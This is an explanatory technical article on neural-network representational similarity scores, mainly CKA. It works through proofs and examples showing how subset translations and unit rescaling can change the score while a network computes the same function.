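# How Representational Similarity Scores Can Be Manipulated and Fooled

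## What a similarity score measures and what counts as fooling it

An artificial neural network processes an input in layers of units, and each unit produces one number, its activation, for every input. The last layer's activations are the output, such as a score for each possible label of a photograph. The activations of the layers in between are the network's internal representation of the input. Researchers often want to know how similar two networks' representations are, and neuroscientists ask the same about two brains, or about a brain and a network.

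The answer is usually a single number, a similarity score. Researchers have used these scores to test whether two copies of a network that start from different random weights develop similar representations, and to match the layers of one network to those of another. Some have used them to claim that separately trained networks converge on similar representations. These uses assume that the score reflects something important about the networks. Proofs and experiments now show that it doesn't always. The score can change a lot while a network still computes the same thing, and it can be near its maximum for two representations that share little. Understanding these results requires knowing how the score is calculated.

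### From activations to one number

The representation of $n$ inputs at one layer of a network is a matrix $X$ of that layer's activations, with one row per input and one column per unit. A second network, or another layer of the same one, gives a second matrix $Y$ for the same inputs in the same order. *ReSi* (2025), a benchmark for similarity measures, defines such a measure as any function that takes two of these matrices and returns one number.

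Comparing the matrices column by column doesn't work, because column 7 of one has no particular relation to column 7 of the other. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) lists this symmetry among the reasons why networks with different weights can have identical input-output behaviour. The two matrices may also have different numbers of columns. The problem is harder in neuroscience. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) explains that testing a model against a brain requires first deciding which unit corresponds to which recorded cell or voxel (a small block of tissue in a brain scan).

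We can avoid this problem by first comparing inputs within each system. Each matrix yields an *n*-by-*n* table of how similar the inputs are to one another, and the table's size doesn't depend on the number of units. As *Representational geometry* explains, this removes the need to match units.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) applies this idea with inner products. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proposed CKA for comparing networks. The usual form, linear CKA, first subtracts from each column its mean. It then forms the tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, whose entries are the inner products between pairs of rows, and treats each table as one long list of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which lies between 0 and 1.

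To illustrate the steps, suppose network A has two units whose activations for four inputs are (8, 5), (8, 3), (2, 5) and (2, 3). The units' mean activations are 5 and 4, and subtracting them gives the first column of activations below. The activations for networks B and C are already centred.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| 2 | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 1, −3 |
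| 3 | −3, 1 | −3, −1 | −1, 3 |
| 4 | −3, −1 | −3, 1 | −1, −3 |

For A, inputs 1 and 2 have the inner product 3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 8. Filling in the rest, with $X$ for A and $Y$ for B:

$$XX^\top=\begin{pmatrix}10&8&-8&-10\\8&10&-10&-8\\-8&-10&10&8\\-10&-8&8&10\end{pmatrix}\qquad YY^\top=\begin{pmatrix}10&8&-10&-8\\8&10&-8&-10\\-10&-8&10&8\\-8&-10&8&10\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the tables entry by entry and adding up the products gives 1,296. The squared entries of each table add up to 1,312, so each table has length √1312, and CKA = 1296/1312 ≈ 0.99.

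That score is almost perfect, but only one of A's two units has a counterpart in B. The first units agree exactly, while the second units have a correlation of zero. A's second unit is positive for inputs 1 and 3, and B's is positive for inputs 1 and 4. Suppose the task is to tell inputs 1 and 3 from inputs 2 and 4. The sign of A's second unit is enough to do this, but in B each group occupies two diagonally opposite corners of a rectangle, so no straight line separates them.

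### Why the largest directions dominate

An equivalent formula explains the 0.99. Kornblith and colleagues use the fact that the sum of products just computed from the two tables equals the sum of the squared inner products between the columns of $X$ and the columns of $Y$. (In the toy case there are four such inner products, 36, 0, 0 and 0, and 36² is 1,296.) Divided by *n* − 1, inner products between centred columns are covariances, so

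$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|\Sigma_{xy}\|_F^2}{\|\Sigma_{xx}\|_F\,\|\Sigma_{yy}\|_F}$$

Here $\Sigma_{xy}$ holds the covariances between the units of one network and the units of the other, and $\Sigma_{xx}$ and $\Sigma_{yy}$ hold the covariances within each network. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Next, describe each representation by its principal components. These are perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along the *i*-th component of $X$, $\mu_j$ the variance along the *j*-th component of $Y$, and $r_{ij}$ the correlation across inputs between the two. Each entry of $\Sigma_{xy}$ is then $\sqrt{\lambda_i\mu_j}\,r_{ij}$, the within-network matrices have only the variances on their diagonals, and the formula becomes

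$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,r_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

A component that both networks share, with the same variance in each, adds $\lambda_i^2$ to the numerator, so each principal component is weighted by the square of its variance. In network A, the first unit carries 90% of the variance and the second 10%, but their weights in the score are 36² = 1,296 and 4² = 16, or about 99% and 1%.

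Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, turned this into a prediction about damage. They replaced a single principal component *k* of a dataset with random noise of the same variance, and derived that the CKA between the original and the damaged copy should be roughly

$$\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

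The approximation assumes that the noise is nearly uncorrelated with the other components, which is reasonable when there are many inputs. Scores from five sets of electrode recordings in monkeys followed the predicted curve closely.

The consequences are severe when one direction dominates. Suppose one component of a layer carries 50% of the variance and fifty others carry 1% each. The squared weights are 0.25 for the large component and 0.0001 for each small one, or 0.005 for all fifty together. By the same reasoning, replacing all fifty with noise changes half of the layer's variance but leaves CKA at about 0.98.

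Kornblith and colleagues considered CKA's weighting an advantage. Earlier methods were also designed to give less weight to low-variance directions, which were thought to matter less, and CKA does this symmetrically for both networks. The researchers left open whether another weighting would work better in some settings.

### What leaves CKA unchanged

CKA stays the same when someone rotates or reflects a representation, reorders its units, or multiplies all activations by one common factor. It does change under most other invertible linear maps, such as stretching one unit and shrinking another. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should not ignore all invertible linear maps, even though the next layer can undo any of them by adjusting its weights. First, they prove that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and the activations of different inputs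 are linearly independent, some invertible map turns its representation into any other of that kind. A measure that ignores all such maps therefore gives all these representations the same score. Second, training depends on relative scale. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions of largest variance, and networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large components. A measure that ignored relative scale would miss that regularity.

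Kornblith and colleagues tested linear CKA by training ten identically built convolutional networks (a type of image classifier) from different starting weights and checking how often a layer's best match in another network was the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA found the matching layer 99.3% of the time. Linear regression found it 45.4% of the time, and no variant of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method whose scores are entirely or partly unaffected by invertible linear maps, got above 15.1%. On Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, all the methods did well, and one form of CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four places in each sublayer where they took the activations. The evidence for CKA was therefore strong for convolutional networks and middling for Transformers, and both experiments tested only how well it matches layers, not whether high-scoring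 layers do the same job.

### The other scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) makes a table of the distances between every pair of inputs in each system, then correlates the two tables. Although this resembles CKA, Cloos and colleagues found that a high score on common versions of RSA did not imply a high CKA score, or the reverse, when they searched for data with chosen values on both measures. The two measures gave the same score once they centred the distance tables and compared them by cosine.

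Procrustes analysis rotates one representation as close as possible to the other and measures the squared distance that remains. Many papers convert this distance into an angle, or into a score on which 1 is a perfect match. A component's weight in the matched part grows with its variance, whereas in CKA it grows with the square of its variance, so low-variance components count for more in Procrustes analysis.

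A regression score is the fraction of variance, $R^2$, explained by predicting each unit of one network as a weighted sum of the other network's units. The score depends on which network is the predictor, since A may predict B better than B predicts A. Researchers often penalize large weights (ridge regression) or test the fit on held-out data.

Two variants of CKA are also used, RBF CKA and debiased CKA. RBF CKA replaces the inner product with a kernel, a function that falls off with the distance between two inputs. Kornblith and colleagues found that it mostly agreed with linear CKA, which most later work has used. Debiased CKA corrects an inflation in the score. Each input's inner product with itself is positive whatever the data, so the two tables resemble each other along the diagonal even when the representations are unrelated, and the effect grows with the number of units. *Correcting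 Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximation for random matrices. Under it, two unrelated layers score about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs if each has 1,000 units, and about 0.99 if each has 100,000. Debiased CKA uses an estimator that removes this effect, so it stays around zero for unrelated data. It ranges from −1 to 1.

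Applied to the toy networks, the main measures do not even agree on whether B or C is closer to A:

| Score | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| RSA (correlation of Euclidean distances) | 0.99 | −0.38 |
| Procrustes mismatch, as a share of the total (0 is a perfect match) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Regression $R^2$, predicting A | 0.90 | 1.00 |

C is A with the first unit's values divided by three and the second's multiplied by three. Regression undoes this rescaling without penalty, so C scores as a perfect match.

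### Two failures, and three meanings of "the same function"

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey, distinguishes functional measures, which compare networks' outputs, from representational measures, which compare their activations. It warns that each gives only a partial view. The failures that matter here arise when someone takes a representational score as evidence about things it doesn't measure, such as the networks' outputs.

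A score is misleadingly low when it is low for two networks that compute the same function. If C's next layer has three times A's weight on the first unit and a third of A's weight on the second, with a bias that corrects for the means, networks A and C return identical outputs for every input, but their CKA is 0.22. Braun and colleagues start from the general version of this rescaling. In a network with two linear layers, applying any invertible matrix to the hidden activations and its inverse to the readout (the weights by which the next layer uses them) leaves the network's output unchanged.

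A similarity score is misleadingly high when the two representations have little in common. Judging how much they have in common requires a separate measure. One option is to count how many principal components of one representation have a match in the other. Another, used by Cloos and colleagues, is to check whether a linear classifier can decode the same task information from both. Network B falls short of network A on both tests, even though their CKA is 0.99.

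"The same function" can mean three things, and the strength of a result depends on which one the study held fixed. The strictest is identical outputs, where the networks return the same numbers for the same inputs. Equal accuracy is a much weaker condition, since two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time may give different answers on up to a fifth of the inputs. The third sense applies to a single layer rather than the whole network. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) propose that two representations are alike in a meaningful way if the same hyperplanes separate their classes with equally wide margins, so that the same linear classifier works on both. They chose this definition because earlier work links separability and wide margins to how well a network does on inputs it has not seen. They also prove that moving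 some of the points and leaving the rest in place can make CKA very low while the same classifier still works.

The same classifier may not separate the inputs in two networks, even if the networks' outputs are identical. A and C produce identical outputs only because their next layers differ. A fixed classifier that adds the two centred activations and checks the sign would label inputs 2 and 3 one way in A and the opposite way in C.

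A CKA of 0.22 between A and C is correct as a statement about geometry. The two do arrange their inputs differently, Kornblith and colleagues built the measure to register differences of scale, and nothing in the proofs or experiments contradicts this reading. The mistake is to infer from 0.22 that two networks work differently, or from 0.99 that they work alike. Davari and colleagues give the clearest reason to distrust that inference. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction in which activations have moved, the move has no effect on anything the network does afterwards, however much it lowers the score.

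## Proof that moving a few points can drive CKA towards zero

Suppose all of a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, so its output has no effect on the network's predictions. If the unit outputs 0 for most inputs and a large number *c* for a few, those few points move a distance *c* along one axis in activation space while the rest stay where they were. Davari and colleagues call this a subset translation. They proved that as *c* grows, the linear CKA between the original representation and the altered copy tends to a fixed value, which is often close to zero. They presented the proof in 2023 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and a workshop version of the work was titled *Deceiving the CKA Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*.

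### The theorem

Let $X$ be the representation of *n* inputs, with centred columns. Leave a fraction $\rho$ of the points in place and move all the others a distance *c* in the direction of a vector $v$ of length 1. Then

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_{\text{unmoved}}\|^2}{V}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$$

Here $\bar x_{\text{unmoved}}$ is the mean of the points that stayed in place, and $V$ is the average squared length of all the activation vectors in $X$. Because the columns are centred, $V$ is also the total variance, the sum of the variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal components. PR is the participation ratio,

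$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

which estimates how many directions carry the variance. It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and it equals the number of units if the variance is the same in every direction. In trained networks it is usually far smaller than the number of units.

The limit depends only on the original representation and which points we move, so it is the same for every direction $v$.

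For small moved groups it is easier to write the limit in terms of the points that move. The mean of all the points is zero, so the two groups' means balance: $\rho\,\bar x_{\text{unmoved}}=-(1-\rho)\,\bar x_{\text{moved}}$. Writing $f=1-\rho$ for the moved fraction and substituting gives

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_{\text{moved}}\|^2}{V}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$$

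The two versions have the same form with the groups exchanged because CKA first subtracts the mean. Moving a tenth of the points to the right therefore has the same effect as moving the other nine tenths to the left. Davari and colleagues state the theorem for cases where at most half of the points stay in place, then use this symmetry in a corollary that covers the rest.

### Deriving the limit

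Davari and colleagues prove the theorem by expanding every inner product and keeping the terms with the highest power of *c*. A shorter derivation of the same formula starts from the form of the moved matrix for very large *c*.

**Centre the moved copy.** The move adds $cv$ to a fraction $f$ of the rows, which shifts the mean by $fcv$. After subtracting the new mean, each moved row has gained $(1-f)cv$ and each unmoved row has lost $fcv$. The centred copy is therefore

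$$Y=X+c\,z\,v^\top$$

where $z$ is a column with one number per input: $1-f$ for the moved inputs and $-f$ for the others.

CKA does not change when we divide all activations by a common factor, so we can use $Y/c=X/c+zv^\top$ instead of $Y$. As *c* grows, $X/c$ goes to zero and only $zv^\top$ remains. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of $v$, so it has rank one, and all the inputs lie at just two points on a single line. Since $v$ has length 1, the input-by-input table of this matrix is $zv^\top v z^\top=zz^\top$, which does not depend on the direction of $v$.

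The numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of $XX^\top$ and $zz^\top$, which equals $\|X^\top z\|^2$. Adding the constant $f$ to every entry of $z$ gives a column with 1 for each moved input and 0 for each of the others. This addition does not change $X^\top z$ because the columns of $X$ sum to zero, so $X^\top z$ is the sum of the moved rows of $X$, which is $fn\,\bar x_{\text{moved}}$. The numerator is therefore $f^2n^2\|\bar x_{\text{moved}}\|^2$.

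**Compute the two norms.** The length of the table $zz^\top$, treated as a list of numbers, is $\|z\|^2$. There are $fn$ entries of size $1-f$ and $(1-f)n$ entries of size $f$, so

$$\|z\|^2=fn(1-f)^2+(1-f)nf^2=nf(1-f)$$

The length of $XX^\top$ is $n\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$. By the definition of the participation ratio, this equals $nV/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$.

**Divide.** The result is

$$\frac{f^2n^2\,\|\bar x_{\text{moved}}\|^2}{nf(1-f)\cdot nV/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}}=\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_{\text{moved}}\|^2}{V}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$$

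The derivation also shows that the limit is the CKA between the original representation and a network with only one unit, which outputs one number for the moved inputs and another for the rest. The altered copy still contains every original activation at full precision, but these no longer count towards the score because almost all of the variance is in one direction.

We can check this on network A from the previous section, whose centred activations for four inputs are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). We leave its two units unchanged and add a third that outputs *c* for input 1 and 0 for the other three. One input in four moves, and its original squared length is 10, equal to $V$. The variances along the two principal components are 9 and 1, so the participation ratio is 100/82, or about 1.22. As *c* grows, CKA between the original and modified activations therefore tends to 1/3 ×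 1 × √1.22 ≈ 0.37.

### One point among 10,000, and one class among ten

Real representations have more inputs and more dimensions. Take a layer with a participation ratio of 25, and suppose that one of 10,000 points moves. If the point is typical, its squared length is about $V$, and the limit is

$$\frac{1}{9999}\times1\times\sqrt{25}\approx0.0005$$

Two representations that agree exactly on 9,999 inputs out of 10,000 can therefore have a CKA near zero. Davari and colleagues state this case as a corollary and offer it as the explanation for CKA's sensitivity to outliers, which others had already observed in experiments.

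The limit is tiny because one point is a tiny fraction of 10,000. They argue that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also contributes by keeping activations small, so that everything in the formula apart from $\rho/(1-\rho)$ should be small. This part of the argument is wrong, because the formula contains only a ratio of squared lengths, which stays the same if every activation is halved. For a typical point the ratio is about 1 whatever the weight decay.

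For the same reason, the limit is not small if the point was already extreme. When a single input accounts for nearly all of a layer's variance, its squared length is about *n* times $V$ and the participation ratio is about 1. The limit is then close to 1, so moving that input hardly changes the score.

Now suppose that one of ten equally large classes moves, and that the squared length of the class mean is half of $V$. With the same participation ratio, the limit is

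$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times0.5\times\sqrt{25}\approx0.28$$

This is far below 1 but also far from zero. The difference between the two cases comes mostly from the factor $f/(1-f)$, which is a thousand times larger for the class. The score also stays above zero because part of the original variance already separated this class from the others, and the altered copy exaggerates that separation. The theorem gives a limit of exactly zero only if the mean of the moved points equals the mean of all the points.

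### How far the points have to move

An infinite distance is a mathematical convenience, so it matters how quickly the score approaches its limit. The covariance form of CKA gives the answer for any *c*. The formula is simplest when $v$ is a direction in which the original activations don't vary at all, like the ignored unit at the start of this section if it used to output a constant. Writing $A=\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$, the score is then

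$$\mathrm{CKA}(c)=\frac{A^2+c^2f^2\|\bar x_{\text{moved}}\|^2}{A\sqrt{A^2+2c^2f^2\|\bar x_{\text{moved}}\|^2+c^4f^2(1-f)^2}}$$

For the two cases above, with the distance measured in multiples of $\sqrt V$ (roughly the length of a typical activation vector), this gives:

| Distance moved | CKA when one class in ten moves | CKA when one point in 10,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
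| 10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.003 |

A class needs to move only about three typical lengths to cut the score in half. A single point has to move about sixty to do the same, and about a hundred to bring the score down to 0.2. The move starts to matter when the variance it creates, $c^2f(1-f)$, is comparable to $A$. For one point in *n*, the distance needed therefore grows with the square root of *n*. A larger dataset lowers the limit for a single outlier, but the point has to move farther to approach it.

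Moving a class by three typical lengths is a modest change, and two networks could plausibly differ in this way. An input with activations a hundred times longer than those of the other inputs seems contrived, but some ordinary trained networks do have dominant datapoints whose activations are large enough to determine the first principal component.

### When the move has no effect on the network

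The ignored unit is the simplest example of a move that changes nothing downstream, but the unit doesn't have to be idle. The next layer multiplies an activation vector $x$ by its weight matrix $W$, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function. For a moved point, the product is

$$(x+cv)W=xW+c\,vW$$

If $v$ is orthogonal to the weight vector of every unit in the next layer, then $vW=0$ and the next layer's output does not change. If no other part of the network uses the activations, the network's outputs are identical for every input, which is the strictest of the three senses of "the same function".

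Directions orthogonal to all of the next layer's weights don't always exist. An output layer for ten classes that reads 64 units has ten weight vectors, which leaves at least 54 independent directions orthogonal to all of them. But a layer of 64 units that feeds another layer of 64 or more may have none, because the weight vectors can span the whole activation space. Moving points along a direction to which the next layer gives only very small weights can still change that layer's output, because the effect is the small weight multiplied by *c*, and *c* has to be large for the score to fall. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's activations past the next layer to later ones, $v$ must be orthogonal to the weights of every layer that reads them.

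Another corollary concerns a single layer and asks for less. Suppose that a hyperplane with normal vector $w$ separates the points that stay from the points that move. If $v$ is orthogonal to $w$, then

$$\langle w,x+cv\rangle=\langle w,x\rangle$$

so each moved point stays on its side of the hyperplane and at the same distance from it. The same linear classifier works before and after the move, with the same margins, for any value of *c*. In a space with *p* dimensions there are $p-1$ independent directions that satisfy this condition, so in a layer with hundreds of units almost all of the space is available. The limit of the CKA is the same as before, since the direction doesn't affect it.

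### Two cubes

Davari and colleagues first tested these predictions on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points at random from a unit cube in 1,000 dimensions, and another 10,000 from a unit cube whose centre was 1.1 away along the first dimension. This leaves a gap of 0.1 between the cubes, so a hyperplane separates them. They then moved the second cube in a random direction and computed the CKA between the original 20,000 points and the new arrangement. Linear CKA quickly dropped below 0.2.

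The theorem predicts a limit of about 0.11 for this arrangement. Each coordinate has a variance of 1/12 within a cube, so $V$ is about 83.6. Almost all of this variance is spread evenly over the 1,000 dimensions, so the participation ratio is about 987. The centre of each cube is 0.55 from the overall centre, which gives a squared distance of about 0.30. Half of the points move, so the first factor is 1 and the limit is 1 × 0.30/83.6 × √987 ≈ 0.11. The limit is low because the gap between the cubes contributed less than half a percent of the original variance.

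The second cube also doesn't have to move far. By the covariance formula, CKA should be about 0.47 after a move of 5 and about 0.22 after a move of 10. Both moves are shorter than the typical distance between two random points in the same cube, which is about 13.

What counts as similar here is open to argument. Davari and colleagues point out that all distances within each cube stay the same, that the cubes remain separate, and that only the distance between them has changed. But half of all pairwise distances are between points in different cubes, and a move of 10 increases these by about a quarter, from roughly 13 to roughly 16. Someone who cares about the overall arrangement could reasonably want a score to fall. A fall from 1 to 0.22 is much harder to justify, because most readers would take it to mean that the two sets of points have little in common.

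### CIFAR-10 activations

The more realistic test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the nine-layer convolutional network that Kornblith and colleagues originally used to test CKA. Davari and colleagues took the activations of 10,000 training images at the last layer before the output. They fitted a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest margins, which classified about 91% of the images correctly. They then moved the activations of one class at a time in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's hyperplanes, and averaged the results over the classes. In a separate test, they moved the activations of a single image and averaged the results over ten such images.

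CKA fell quickly when a whole class moved, although one linear classifier still got more than 90% right on both versions. It also fell a long way when a single point moved, but only at distances in the thousands. Davari and colleagues, whose plot extends to 5,000, call the distance for a single point relatively high. This difference is consistent with the table above, where a single point has to move about twenty times as far as a class to halve the score.

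Their statement that the values drop to 0 when a class is moved is harder to reconcile with the theorem. By their formula, this requires the mean of the moved class to be very close to the mean of all the images, relative to the spread of the activations. If the ten classes were tight clusters spaced evenly around the centre, the participation ratio would be 9 and the limit would be 1/9 × 1 × √9 = 1/3. A linear classifier gets 91% accuracy from this layer, so the classes must be at least fairly distinct, and I would expect the limit to be low but visibly above zero. The claim that the score collapses while the classifier keeps working does not depend on this detail.

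This experiment held linear separability fixed but not the network's outputs, because the hyperplanes came from the support vector machine rather than the network's output layer. Keeping the outputs identical would require moving the points in a direction orthogonal to the output layer's ten weight vectors. Such directions exist because the network has 64 units at that point, and the theorem gives the same limit for them.

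### Nonlinear kernels

The kernel that RBF CKA uses in place of the inner product of two inputs is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *d* is the distance between them and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades. Kornblith and colleagues chose $\sigma$ as a fraction of the median distance between inputs. In the cube test, Davari and colleagues found that RBF CKA also dropped below 0.2 when $\sigma$ was equal to the median or to half of it. When $\sigma$ was 0.2 times the median, the move had no effect on the score.

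The failure of the wide kernels is not surprising, because RBF CKA tends to linear CKA as the bandwidth grows, so a wide kernel shares the weaknesses of the linear one. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) cites a theorem by Alvarez for this limit.

The narrow kernel's resistance comes from the high dimension of the data rather than from robustness. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all pairs of points in a cube are separated by about the median distance. With $\sigma$ at 0.2 times the median, the similarity of a typical pair is exp(−12.5), or about four millionths, while the similarity of each point to itself is 1. The table of similarities is therefore almost exactly 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. Any two sets of points with tables like this have a CKA near 1, even if the sets are unrelated. In a related result, Islam and colleagues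 found that the CKA between two clouds whose points did not correspond rose with the number of dimensions.

Davari and colleagues similarly write that a small bandwidth captures only very local and possibly trivial relationships. They cite the layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues, in which RBF CKA found the matching layer 80.6% of the time with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median, against 99.1% at 0.4 and 99.3% at 0.8. On Transformers, the narrowest bandwidth also had the lowest accuracy at all four places where Kornblith and colleagues took the activations. Still, 80.6% is well above the accuracy of linear regression and CCA on the same convolutional networks, so the narrow kernel does carry information about real layers, which have fewer effective dimensions than the cubes. But it is the least informative of the kernels tested, and choosing it gives up some of the sensitivity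 that made CKA attractive.

Islam and colleagues repeated the translation test with two uniform clouds. CKA fell as the distance between them grew, even with a smaller bandwidth, so a narrow kernel is probably not a dependable fix even for this one problem. Variants of CKA that keep only each point's nearest neighbours settled at a constant, higher value. A point's neighbours are in its own cloud both before and after the move, so a table built from neighbours barely changes. Such a table therefore contains almost no information about how far apart the clouds are, which is a drawback if that distance matters.

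Nobody has proved a version of the theorem for nonlinear kernels, but Davari and colleagues suggest a way to extend it. A kernel of this type is equivalent to an inner product in another, usually much higher-dimensional space, and they expect the theorem to apply to changes in the activations that amount to a subset translation in that space. This can't work as stated for the RBF kernel. Every input has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself, so every point in the higher-dimensional space has length 1 and can't move further than 2 from where it started. The translation distance therefore can't go to infinity, as the theorem requires, and the evidence that RBF CKA fails in the same way is experimental.

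### Who makes the moves

In all of these tests the researchers moved the points by hand, and the theorem compares a representation with an edited copy of itself. Neither shows how often two separately trained networks differ by a subset translation. Davari and colleagues say that they don't intend to cast doubt on linear CKA or on recent work that uses it, and that the problematic changes may never occur in many applications. They urge the most caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was trained, as with the growing use of pretrained models released by others.

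They have one piece of evidence that a subset translation can arise without anyone specifying it. When they trained a network to match a chosen CKA map, the optimisation pushed a group of points from one class away from all the other points.

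## Networks that compute the same function with different representations

Imagine a hidden layer of 100 units whose activations are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1. Multiply one unit's activations by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The next layer receives exactly what it received before, so the network's outputs are identical for every input. The original layer's covariance matrix has 100 ones on its diagonal, which gives a norm of 10. In the rescaled layer one of those entries becomes 100, so the norm is √(100² + 99). The covariances between the two versions are 10 for the rescaled unit and 1 for each of the others, and their squares add up to 199. The covariance form of CKA therefore gives

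$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{199}{10\sqrt{10099}}\approx0.20$$

A factor of 3 gives a score of 0.80, and a factor of 5 gives 0.46. As the factor grows, the score tends to 0.1, or $1/\sqrt N$ for a layer of *N* such units, so it can fall further in wider layers. Unlike a subset translation, rescaling doesn't need a direction that later layers ignore, and it works on units that the network depends on. It also works for rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, because multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

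### Every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network

Braun and colleagues studied a network with two linear layers, $\hat y=W_2W_1x$, whose hidden activations are $h=W_1x$, and worked out all the ways to change its hidden representations without changing its function. Training minimises the mean squared error. Unless the hidden layer is a bottleneck, narrower than both the input and the output, the best network fits the training data as well as ordinary linear regression. Many pairs of weight matrices reach that optimum, and the description below covers all of them, however the weights were found.

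Invertible maps that the readout undoes account for some of these pairs, but not all. Braun and colleagues divide the input directions into those that matter for the output, those that vary in the training data but don't matter, and those that never vary in the training data. Write the regression solution as $USV^\top$, its singular value decomposition. The columns of $V$ are the relevant input directions, the columns of $U$ are the output directions they drive, and the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the strengths. Every optimal first layer then has the form

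$$W_1=Q\sqrt S\,V^\top+\Gamma_1P_i+\Gamma_2P_u$$

where $P_i$ and $P_u$ pick out the irrelevant and the unobserved directions. $Q$ can be any matrix with linearly independent columns, and $\Gamma_2$ can be any matrix at all. $\Gamma_1$ is nearly as free. It may even mix irrelevant inputs into the hidden directions that carry the relevant ones, provided the same irrelevant inputs also leave a trace elsewhere in the layer, so that the readout can subtract them.

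Within this large set, Braun and colleagues single out solutions that also minimize some quantity. Here, the size of a matrix means the sum of its squared entries.

| Solutions | What is smallest, given optimal training error | Inner products between the inputs' hidden activations |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | no further requirement | almost any |
| Least-squares | $W_2W_1$ | almost any |
| Minimum representation norm | hidden activations plus $W_2$ | unique |
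| Minimum weight norm | $W_1$ plus $W_2$ | unique |

All the other types are special cases of the first, but they are not all nested within one another. Minimum-weight-norm solutions are also least-squares solutions, but minimum-representation-norm solutions generally are not, because they leave the weights from unobserved input directions free. The two minimum-norm types coincide, up to a common scale that CKA ignores, when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

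To show how much the first two types allow, Braun and colleagues used a task with 16 items arranged in a hierarchy. Each item is represented by a random vector, and the 31 outputs indicate which branches of the hierarchy it belongs to (a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable, but not a bird). They found optimal weights for which the hidden activations of the 16 items form the shape of an elephant. The table of inner products had plenty of structure, but none of it reflected the hierarchy.

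Sixteen random vectors in 16 dimensions are linearly independent, so the first layer can map them to any 16 hidden vectors. If those hidden vectors are also linearly independent, some readout can map them to whatever outputs the task requires.

The minimum-norm solutions lose this freedom because rescaling a hidden unit changes the norm. If the unit's squared activations sum to *a* and its squared outgoing weights to *b*, multiplying the activations by *t* and dividing the weights by *t* changes the total from $a+b$ to $t^2a+b/t^2$. This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at only one positive *t*, so the rescaling described at the start of this section is no longer possible. The solutions can still be rotated or reflected, and CKA also ignores those changes. In the hierarchy task, the minimum-representation-norm solution gave more similar activations to items that were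 closer in the hierarchy.

Each type of solution has a unique similarity table, but the two tables can differ. Suppose a network must copy 100 uncorrelated inputs to 100 outputs, and one input has a variance of 100 while the others have a variance of 1. By Braun and colleagues' formulas, the hidden variances are 100 and 1 in the minimum-weight-norm solution, and in the ratio 10 to 1 in the minimum-representation-norm solution. The CKA between the two is $1099/\sqrt{10099\times199}$, or about 0.78, even though both networks compute the same function and neither contains anything superfluous.

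### The same representation with different functions

Conversely, networks with the same representation can compute different functions. The elephant-shaped layer would work equally well for any other set of labels on the same 16 items, with a different readout. Two networks with the same first layer have a CKA of exactly 1 there, even if their readouts are unrelated.

Braun and colleagues tested how this affects comparisons, using networks with 16 hidden units on small random regression tasks with four training inputs and two outputs. They let the networks drift through the set of optimal solutions, then predicted one network's hidden activations from another's by ridge regression. The average $R^2$ was only slightly higher for pairs that computed the same function than for pairs that computed different ones. The type of solution mattered much more. Least-squares solutions predicted other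 networks' activations well whatever functions those networks computed, whereas minimum-norm solutions predicted the activations of least-squares solutions poorly even when both computed the same function.

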